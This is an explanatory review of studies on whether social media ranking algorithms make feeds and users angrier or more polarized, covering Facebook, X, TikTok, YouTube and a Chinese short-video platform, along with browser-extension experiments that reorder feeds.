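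Much of what is known about the consequences comes from internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. In them, Facebook researchers wrote that the changes were making the News Feed "an angrier place". Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* recounts that the researchers had found publishers and political parties reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a 2019 internal report said that unnamed parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India felt the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because that was what spread.

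This is unusually direct testimony about the second loop, because the people who changed their posts were explaining why. But a party that campaigns negatively has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook, and the complaints don't show how much more negative the posts became.

Facebook defended the change, saying it was meant to improve people's experience by prioritizing posts that inspire interactions, particularly conversations, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. It also argued that partisan divisions have a much longer history. Both points could be true and the internal researchers could still be right, because a well-meant change can make an old division worse.

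Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States. In the first half of 2019, total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers said only that it "seems possible" that the ranking was responsible, and the shift came toward the end of 2018, many months after the algorithm change launched. The study counted shares, so it shows which posts spread but can't confirm the claim that parties changed what they wrote.

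### The rise of anger on X

*The Rise of Anger* (2026), a Harvard working paper, tracks the content of posts over a much longer period, including tweets by members of Congress and by Americans whose accounts the researchers matched to voter registers. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of policy-related sentences expressing anger rose by 35 percent in voters' tweets and by 72 percent in tweets by members of Congress. These are relative increases, so a 35 percent rise would take a share of 20 percent to 27 percent. Angry tweets got around 60 percent more retweets than tweets with no emotion, which gives both groups a reason to write them.

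Earlier drafts of the project contained much larger numbers, which still circulate. In April 2026, Social Media Today reported that the angry share of citizens' policy posts had grown from 20 to 50 percent. The May 2025 draft, *Emotions and Policy Views* by Algan, Davoine and colleagues, relied on the 762 users who retweeted the parties' official accounts most often and were hardly typical citizens. By December 2025, Algan and colleagues had added the matched voters, but they still put the rise among them at 95 percent. The direction of the trend is the same in every version, but its size evidently depends a great deal on the sample and the method.

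The researchers also tested whether emotion changes people's views on policy. In November 2024 they surveyed 3,800 Americans, randomly assigning them to watch one of two videos or, in the control group, neither. One video, meant to cause negative emotions, showed people trapped in Californian wildfires and portrayed government corruption and corporate greed as making the disasters worse. The other showed calm landscapes with peaceful music. Participants then answered questions about trade, immigration, taxes and other issues.

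The negative video increased support for protectionism, restrictive immigration policies and redistribution. It did not make people more populist, but the positive video made them less populist. In a second experiment, on climate change, the researchers compared a frightening wildfire video with one that also blamed the power company PG&E for neglecting its equipment and the government for favoring corporations. The video that assigned blame made people angry and increased their support for climate policies, while the one that didn't had no detectable effect.

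Algan and colleagues chose videos about wildfires because wildfires are unrelated to trade or immigration, so any change in views on those topics would have to come from the emotion rather than from information. This design works well for those two topics but less well for redistribution, since a video about corporate greed gives viewers a reason to want it, and for climate policy, since the angry video contained facts and accusations that the frightening one lacked. People also answered right after watching, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. The experiment makes it plausible that angry posts change policy views, but nobody in it read a post or used a feed, and preferring tariffs is different from being hostile toward the other party.

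### Turnover, politics and other rewards

Algan and colleagues attributed about 80 percent of the increase in anger on X to the same users posting more angrily, and about 20 percent to angrier people joining while calmer ones left. This split comes from the version with the larger estimate of the increase, so it may change. Engagement may also contribute to the turnover. If calm posts get little response, some of the people who write them may stop posting, which would make posts angrier on average even if no one had learned to post differently.

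Political events are a stronger rival explanation. Anger among American users jumped in 2016 and has remained high since. Donald Trump won the presidency and Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking that same year, so timing alone can't show which caused the jump. *La démocratie émotionnelle est-elle gouvernable?* (Algan, 2026) found that anger in French political posts on X had risen by more than 66 percent since the yellow vest protests of 2018. If ranking alone had started the increase, it would probably have begun at about the same time in both countries. The different dates suggest that political events set it off, although ranking may have amplified or prolonged it.

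Politicians have also become more hostile in email newsletters, which no algorithm ranks. In *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025) analyzed 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. The messages became more partisan and more negative on all three channels. A general change in politics is the simpler explanation, though members may have carried habits from social media into their newsletters. Some of that change is older than social media. Gennaro and Ash found in *Emotion and Reason in Political Language* (2022) that emotional language in congressional speeches had been increasing since the late 1970s.

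What politicians post also depends on whether their party is in power. In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) studied four million tweets by members of Congress and found that the governing side tends to claim credit while the opposition assigns blame. Angry posts bring extra retweets to both sides, so ranking alone does not explain this pattern. Citizens' anger, however, has not risen and fallen with changes in power. An earlier summary of the Harvard project, *Emotions and policy views* by Algan, Stantcheva and colleagues (2025), describes it as persistently triggered, which is consistent with either a learned habit or a lasting political conflict.

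None of these explanations rules out learning from feedback, and there is some direct evidence of it among politicians. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) found that incivility in 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress rose by 23 percent over a decade. Rude members replacing polite ones did not fully explain the rise. Members tended to become more uncivil after their uncivil tweets got an especially strong response. As with ordinary users, though, a heated political fight could cause both the strong response and the later incivility.

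There is good evidence that politicians don't always post about the issues that get the most engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, examined over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Divisive issues such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than the economy or health care, yet candidates mostly discussed the issues that voters cared about. Even the candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive issues raised them no more often. One reason is that the extra engagement usually shrank as a candidate kept returning to the same issue. The study doesn't exclude an effect on tone, because a candidate can keep discussing health care but become angrier about it.

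Politicians who insult people are also rewarded outside the feed. *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention* (Dolan, 2026) reports that politicians who often use personal insults get far more media attention, but have no more success in elections or in passing laws. They might keep insulting their opponents even if X ranked their posts lower.

Payments to creators are a less convincing explanation for the overall trend. X began sharing advertising revenue with some users in 2023, years after anger had jumped, and most registered voters on the platform don't post for a living. Payments could still strongly affect the minority who do, because a furious reply can earn them money as well as attention.

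## Whether feeds and users drift over time

Repeated measurements of the same feed or the same person can reveal drift that a single audit misses. The most detailed evidence that a commercial recommender changes its recommendations after a small event comes from a nonpolitical campaign.

### A campaign against late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022 to get people to sleep more. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign and, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised the clips' ranking scores for those users. The boost ended once a user's feed contained one of the clips, so each person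 got at most one boosted video, on a platform where a typical feed has about 400 videos a day.

The campaign backfired. While it ran, the assigned users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. The increase in total use settled at just under 1 percent and was no longer detectable after the sixth week.

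Only 18.5 percent of the assigned users got a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group, so the effect on those who got one must have been larger than the average effect across all assigned users. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised a person's late-night use by 93 percent. The true percentage is probably lower, because they divided the increase by an average that includes people who never use the app at night, but anyone shown a reminder (a boosted clip) was already on the app at that hour.

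Luo and colleagues explain the result with a model that has three periods. Before the campaign, the system underestimates how much some users like celebrity clips. It rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. During the campaign, the bonus puts a clip in the feed and the users respond to it. After the campaign, the system uses those responses to revise its estimate, and the improved feed keeps people watching even though the bonus is gone. Leaving out random noise, the revised estimate is:

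m₂ = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

Here m₀ is the old estimate, θ is the user's true preference and ω is the weight of the new evidence, between 0 and 1. The model assumes a penalty for changing the recommendations, so the system changes them only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. Suppose the true preference is 0.9, the old estimate is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Everyday feedback with a weight of 0.1 would move the estimate by 0.04, so the recommendations would stay the same. Responses to the campaign with a weight of 0.5 would move it by 0.2, to 0.7, and the system would start recommending different videos.

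Luo and colleagues think it unlikely that the clips worked mainly by changing the users, for example by advertising celebrities to them, because the recommendations changed systematically. Categories that fans of celebrity videos had often seen in their feeds before the campaign, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations and kept it for the next eight weeks. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended. If the clips had worked as advertisements, this increase should have been larger in categories close to celebrity entertainment, but it was not significantly larger there. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, stayed the same.

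This evidence has some weak points. The share of games in the feed rose by 3.9 percent of its earlier level, but that of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5 percent during the campaign and 0.6 percent afterward. If the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most. Staying up later could also change a feed by itself if people prefer games and anime at 2 a.m., and a new habit of staying up would continue that effect after the campaign. The model also predicts the largest changes for users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that prediction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The researchers could not see the system's estimates of its users, so they had to infer from the feeds that those estimates had changed.

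Whichever explanation is right, a very small and temporary change in the feed affected behavior for weeks. The effects shrank over time instead of spiraling. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about current affairs was 1.3 percent lower than in the control group, although the number of such videos rose slightly because people were watching more. Luo and colleagues measured neither emotions nor beliefs, and a recommender might learn more or less from a furious reply to a political insult than from a response to a celebrity's bedtime message.

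### Two weeks of politics on TikTok

Sock puppet accounts are useful for studying feed drift because their preferences stay as the researchers set them. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* distinguishes several ways an algorithm could treat such accounts. A static algorithm would identify a user's mix of partisan content and keep serving it. A polarizing algorithm would serve more and more content from the side the user prefers, and a biased one would move everyone toward the same party.

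Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed 68 accounts, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. In the main test of political drift, each account first searched for one topic, and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took a particular side. It then scrolled its For You feed for about an hour a day for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and speech transcript to determine whether the account would watch, like and bookmark the video or skip it. The accounts also watched any cooking videos they came across, as a neutral comparison.

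The outcome depended on the topic. Over the 15 days, the eight accounts interested in US politics got 5,117 videos about it, and the eight interested in claims that the earth is flat got 735 on that topic. The figures for vaccination and climate change were 126 and 6. Accounts that had sought out anti-vaccine videos got an average of only two videos about vaccines. Flat-earth videos became more common at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. Pecher and colleagues note that cooking is very popular on TikTok, which may partly explain this.

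The political accounts came closest to what a static algorithm would produce. After the first day, politics took up a large part of their feeds, and the ratio of politics to cooking then stayed about the same, except during two short periods when TikTok tried out other topics. Accounts that had started with one side's content kept getting mostly that, and their feeds did not drift toward either party.

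The four accounts in the January test, which liked left- and right-leaning videos equally, drifted slightly. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their political recommendations went from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. If the score is the difference between the two shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85 to 90 percent of those recommendations. Most of the imbalance was present from the start, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events in the United States may have contributed to it. Ibrahim and colleagues had found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024, so the direction of the skew is evidently not fixed.

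These accounts never typed an angry reply or lingered on a video they disliked, so they could only reveal a loop driven by agreement. They also showed interest more strongly than most people do. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that watched partisan videos but did nothing else did not get a meaningfully political feed. Fifteen days is also short compared with the years people spend on a platform, and Pecher and colleagues say measuring long-term drift would take months.

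### The rabbit hole on YouTube

The best-known claim about drift is that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that the site might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube recommendations, concluded that the recommendations can create pathways to problematic content. But a pathway can exist without many people taking it, so other researchers recorded what people watched.

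*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Most of the data predate 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend fewer borderline videos, so they cover the period that gave rise to the accusation that its recommendations pulled people toward the extremes. If they did, far-right videos should have been more common late in a viewing session and in longer sessions. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were about equally common throughout, and slightly more common near the beginning. They were also no more common in longer sessions than in shorter ones. Viewers reached 36 percent of far-right videos from another YouTube video and 41 percent from other websites.

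This is good evidence against a rabbit hole that works within an evening. A slower one could work across sessions, because YouTube keeps a record of what people watched before, but the data on this are harder to interpret. The share of users who got most of their YouTube news from far-right channels stayed at about 0.05 percent and shrank slightly after 2016. Yet far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. The remaining viewers may have grown more committed, YouTube may have become better at finding videos for them, or the channels may have started making longer or more appealing videos. The browsing records can't separate these explanations because they don't include the recommendations people saw.

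Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, also recorded the recommendations. During the second half of 2020, a browser extension saved the YouTube pages that 1,181 Americans visited, for a median of 133 days. The researchers used lists of "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized and of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent. They then counted how often a viewer's click met the first of four conditions, the first two, the first three, and all four.

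| Condition | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1 percent of participants met all four conditions in reaching an extremist channel. Most viewers had chosen these channels in some way. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of views of extremist videos, and about half of visits to those videos came from outside YouTube.

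The last two conditions exclude people whom recommendations may have influenced earlier. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018, subscribed, and watched it every day in 2020 would not count. Chen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound and acknowledge that susceptible people may have become radicalized before the 2019 changes. Even 3 percent of American adults would be several million people. On the other hand, the definition would also count a single click from a music video to Joe Rogan's channel, which shows little movement toward extremism.

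A bot can test where recommendations lead if someone always follows them. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave 100,000 accounts political leanings from very left to very right by training each on 100 videos. Each account then played YouTube's next suggestion 20 times in a row. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average position of the very left videos shown to very left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of the very right videos shown to very right accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79. These shifts are statistically significant but too small to matter much.

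The share of recommendations going to channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose more, from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and then fell. About 36 percent of the accounts came across at least one such channel. The list is broad, however, and includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalists and QAnon believers. Haroon and colleagues also found that accounts trained on a balanced mix of left and right got mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a study that used 360 bots, found a lean in the opposite direction.

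### Bots that copy real viewers

Browsing records mix the viewer's choices with YouTube's suggestions, while a bot that follows every suggestion makes no choices at all. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches:

1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing history.
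2. Four bots, each with its own account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's other 60 videos. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule: always play the top video in the sidebar, play a random one from the sidebar, or play a random one from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored all the videos by how partisan their channels were and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the copying bot's score.

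A positive difference means the person's own path was more partisan than the path of YouTube's suggestions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated the procedure for 125 viewing histories, mostly from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For viewers of centrist news, the paths hardly differed. For far-right viewers, the suggestions led to more moderate videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The rule-following bots' videos also did not become more extreme relative to the person's choices over the 60 steps.

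In the earlier browsing records, people who watched four far-right videos in one session later watched about 31 seconds more of such videos per day than similar people who had not. Their interest was apparently already growing when they binged. YouTube doesn't seem to have caused the increase by recommending more of the same, because after a binge, bots that followed its recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched.

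In a second experiment, bots copied the history of a far-right viewer and then that of someone who watched moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 moderate videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage took longer to change, especially after a long far-right history, and still included a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A viewer who loses interest in extreme videos can therefore change most of the feed fairly quickly, which is evidence against the idea that an old user model traps people. The same responsiveness would also let the feed shift quickly toward extreme videos if a viewer started watching them.

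An important limit of the comparison is that it contrasts a person's choices with following the recommendations, but none of the bots used YouTube without recommendations. Suppose that one suggestion in ten is extremist and a viewer clicks only on those. A bot that picked suggestions at random would watch extremist videos 10 percent of the time, while the viewer would watch only extremist videos. The recommender would seem to have a moderating effect, although the viewer might never have found most of those videos without it.

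Chen and colleagues' data suggest a milder version of this. When people were watching an extremist video, 54 percent of the recommendations they saw led to alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74 percent of the recommendations they followed. These viewers chose more extreme videos than YouTube offered on average, which is consistent with the bot results. YouTube also made such videos easy to choose, since they made up more than half of its suggestions.

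The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, so the experiment would miss anything the system takes months to learn, as well as changes in the company's formula. And because the bots copied people's completed viewing histories, the experiment could not show whether the recommendations would have changed what those people wanted to watch.

### Feelings after using Twitter

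In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024) sent 252 American Twitter users five short surveys a day for a week in 2021. Each survey asked whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how they felt, and had them rate their warmth toward Democrats and Republicans on a feeling thermometer. The researchers measured outrage by adding up the answers for anger, disgust and repulsion. They compared each person's answers after using Twitter with the same person's answers at other times, adjusting for the previous survey.

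After using Twitter, people reported 0.19 SD more outrage and 0.03 SD more affective polarization. They also felt more bored and slightly worse overall, but had a stronger sense of belonging. For comparison, the researchers found that talking to someone in person was associated with a 0.15 SD increase in well-being, so the association with outrage is fairly large for everyday life and the one with polarization is tiny.

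The 0.03 SD increase per visit cannot be multiplied by years of use to estimate a long-run effect. If one visit a day permanently added that much, a person's polarization would rise by 11 SD in a year, which is absurd. Either most of the increase fades or Twitter did not cause it. People who used Twitter more often were also not detectably more outraged or polarized on average, though they should have been if the effects accumulated. But the sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.35 SD or more between people, so a substantial long-run effect could have gone undetected.

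The direction of cause is also uncertain. Outrage was higher when people had used Twitter to look for information. Twitter may have made them angry, but shocking news could also have angered them and sent them to Twitter to read about it. The study did not record which posts people saw or compare different feeds, so it can't show whether the ranking algorithm contributed.

Chen and colleagues' YouTube study comes closer to linking a feed with attitudes over several years. Many participants answered questions about race and gender in both 2018 and 2020. People who scored higher on hostile sexism in 2018 watched far more alternative and extremist videos two years later. The study's statistical model predicts less than half a minute of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest possible score and more than six hours for someone with the highest. These attitudes existed before the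 recorded viewing, which suggests that people sought out videos that suited them.

The two surveys also gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. Such attitudes seem to change slowly, although the correlations would also be high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. The study can't test whether viewing changed participants' attitudes, because they answered the second survey before the extension began recording and weren't surveyed again afterward. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did measure attitudes after viewing, but its experiments covered only a single session of up to five videos.

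### The heaviest viewers

As with misleading posts, averages can hide what happens to the few heaviest viewers. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6 percent of participants, equivalent to about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is too few to study how someone becomes such a viewer. The experiment with copying bots deliberately included more such viewers, but its heaviest far-right category contained only 17 viewing histories.

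Rare effects are even harder to detect. YouTube has about 250 million users in the United States. If its recommendations radicalized one user in 10,000, that would be 25,000 people, but a sample of 1,181 would most likely include none of them. The panel of 309,813 would include about 31, too few to noticeably change the averages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say they can learn little from their browsing data about the radicalization of individuals or small groups. Looking only at the people who already watch the most could also miss these users, because someone who is being radicalized might still watch mostly ordinary videos.

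Like the opinion models, the YouTube studies measure ideology (or a channel's presence on a list) rather than hostility. A person whose recommendations gradually moved from calm reports to furious attacks on the other party, all from large partisan news channels, could show no drift on these measures. The results contradict the claim that YouTube routinely leads ordinary viewers to the political fringe, but they provide little evidence on whether feeds become angrier while staying within the mainstream.

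## Experiments that change what is recommended

To test whether hostile posts change the people who read them, researchers can randomly choose who sees fewer of them. They used to need a platform's cooperation to do this, but now they can alter people's feeds themselves with a browser extension that volunteers install.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page requests posts from X's server, which returns a list of about 35 items, five of them ads. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that intercepts this list before the page displays it. The extension sends the list to the researchers' own server, which reorders the posts and sends them back. The page then displays them as if X had chosen that order.

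The server has only seconds to classify the posts. In this study, a small language model first picked out the political ones. A larger model, GPT-3.5, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. Four covered dislike of the other party's supporters and support for undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates. The other four covered opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and biased treatment of political facts. A post with at least four of the eight traits counted as hostile.

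To demote a hostile post, the server multiplied its position by its number of traits and by ten, and moved it down that many places. A post in third place with five traits would drop 150 places, where only someone who kept scrolling would see it. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds.

The method works only in a desktop browser, so participants' phones keep showing the ordinary feed. The researchers also can't search all of the platform's posts for better ones, so they have to use what the platform sends or what they collect themselves.

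### A week with fewer or more hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues recruited American X users in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. The 1,256 people who finished took part for ten days, and the extension did not change their feeds for the first three. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension demoted hostile posts, and the treated group saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 participants, it inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning, and the treated group saw 23 percent more than the control group.

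In the study, published in *Science* in 2025, participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer the day after the experiment ended. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval, 0.2 to 4.1). Those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The two results are more convincing together than either is alone because opposite treatments had opposite effects, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could be tiny or twice the estimates.

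The two effects are about the same size, although the first treatment changed more posts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile before the treatment began. The first treatment therefore removed about 15 hostile posts a day, while the second added about four. The similar effects may be due to chance. The added posts may also have been more hostile than the removed ones, because the extension chose them from the 100 most hostile posts available. Most were probably attacks on the other party, since they came from the feeds of people on the participant's own side.

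Seventy-four percent of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. After a correction for testing several outcomes, the treatments had no significant effect on the other political attitudes in the survey, such as support for partisan violence.

### How long the anger lasts

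The extension also placed short questions in the feed, designed to look like posts. Some asked people to rate how angry or sad they felt from 0 to 100. Anger was 5.1 points lower in the group with fewer hostile posts and 5.1 points higher in the group with more. Sadness was 3.7 points lower and 4.4 points higher, respectively, while calm and excitement did not change significantly. In the survey after the experiment, none of the differences in emotion was significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived.

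They may be right, but the two measurements differed in more than timing. The question in the feed asked how people felt at that moment, and in the feeds with hostile posts it usually came just after one. The later survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, which was the week of the treatment, so it did not measure how angry they were a day later. The answers ranged from "never" to "all the time". Even if each burst of anger had lasted only a minute, people who had more of them should have remembered feeling angry more often. The later result therefore suggests that the anger was too slight, or the question too coarse, for a difference to appear in people's memories. To find out how fast the anger fades, researchers would have to repeat the same question at set times after the last hostile post.

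The evidence on feelings toward the other party is better, because the thermometer questions in the feed and in the later survey were similar. During the treatment, people shown fewer hostile posts were 3.2 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group, and people shown more were 2.6 degrees colder. The next day the differences were 2.1 and 2.5 degrees. Much of the effect apparently lasted at least a day, though the estimates are too imprecise to give a rate of decline. A post could therefore leave someone colder toward the other party after the anger it caused has gone.

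### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In the days before the treatment, participants in the X experiment reposted 0.68 percent of the political posts they saw and 0.48 percent of the other posts. They reposted hostile political posts about as often as other political posts (0.66 and 0.67 percent) and liked them less often (4.6 and 5.2 percent). This seems to contradict the studies that found that posts with attacks and outrage were shared more.

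One possible reason is that X had already selected all these posts. If a ranker shows only posts with high enough predicted engagement, users never see dull but civil posts, and the civil posts they do see are unusually engaging. The comparison also covers only likes and reposts, but X gives much more weight to replies, where hostile posts may do best.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured the appeal of hostility more directly, by removing it and observing what people did. They studied 742 people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022. After two weeks without changes, a browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier scored above 0.3 for toxicity for six weeks. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. The extension hid 6.6 percent of the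 content the platforms would have shown, and average toxicity fell by 73 percent.

The treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9 percent) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7 percent), with no significant change on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit. Toxic posts evidently helped hold people's attention. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time, but their results are compatible with these. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day on X and the control group 47, a 10 percent difference that could be due to chance in a study of that size.

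In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts make people curious, so they may click on posts they would rather not have seen.

Hiding toxic posts also reduced the average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. Because participants were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than most that reading hostile posts leads people to write more hostile ones. But the participants may not have become less hostile themselves, since they also had fewer insults to answer.

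The experiment also provides a rare test of whether a feed adapts when its user stops responding to hostility. The extension hid posts after they had arrived, without notifying the platforms, so the researchers could record what the platforms would have shown. During the six weeks, the average toxicity of those posts was 0.064 for the treated group and 0.063 for the control group. The platforms kept sending treated users posts about as toxic as the control group's, even though treated users couldn't reply to the toxic posts that were hidden.

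If replying to toxic posts leads the systems to recommend more of them, the supply should have fallen, but it did not. Phone use may be one reason, since participants did about 40 percent of their Twitter and Facebook browsing on phones, where they could still see and answer toxic posts. The figures also include comments, whose tone depends partly on who joins the discussion. The systems may also have been learning about topics rather than tone, in which case someone who kept reading civil posts about politics would still have been offered uncivil ones. The result nonetheless counts against a fast, strong feedback loop between replies and recommendations on these platforms in 2022. The researchers did not measure whether the less toxic feeds changed political attitudes.

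### Five alternative rankings during an election

Most of these studies were short or covered one platform. Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, in which a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users from September 2024, two months before the presidential election. The 9,386 participants formed a control group and five treatment groups, each with a different ranking. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition.

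Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. Uprank Bridging favored "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content. The other three brought in new posts:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
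- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The polarization index combined the gap between people's thermometer ratings of the parties with the gap in how comfortable they were having friends from each. The experience index covered useful information, meaningful connections, upsetting content and content people considered bad for the world. In the table, a dagger marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

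| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
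| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings combined, polarization was 0.027 SD lower than in the control group. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, was 1.5 degrees smaller. People seem to have become slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, but neither change is significant on its own.

This is weak evidence of a very small effect. The 1.5-degree change is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only the combined index is, with a p-value of about 0.02, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for the study's ten primary outcomes. However, polarization was the main target of most of the rankings, and all five estimates are in the same direction. The estimates are too close together, given their margins of error, to establish which ranking works best.

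When the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate was again −0.027 SD. When they excluded everyone who used X in the two weeks before the treatment, it was −0.015 SD and not significant. The second result might mean that changes to X mattered most, but the first suggests otherwise.

Although the interventions reduced polarization, they worsened reported experiences by 0.038 SD overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and unwelcome views can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. Demoting toxic posts reduced polarization by about as much as Add News did, without significantly worsening reported experiences.

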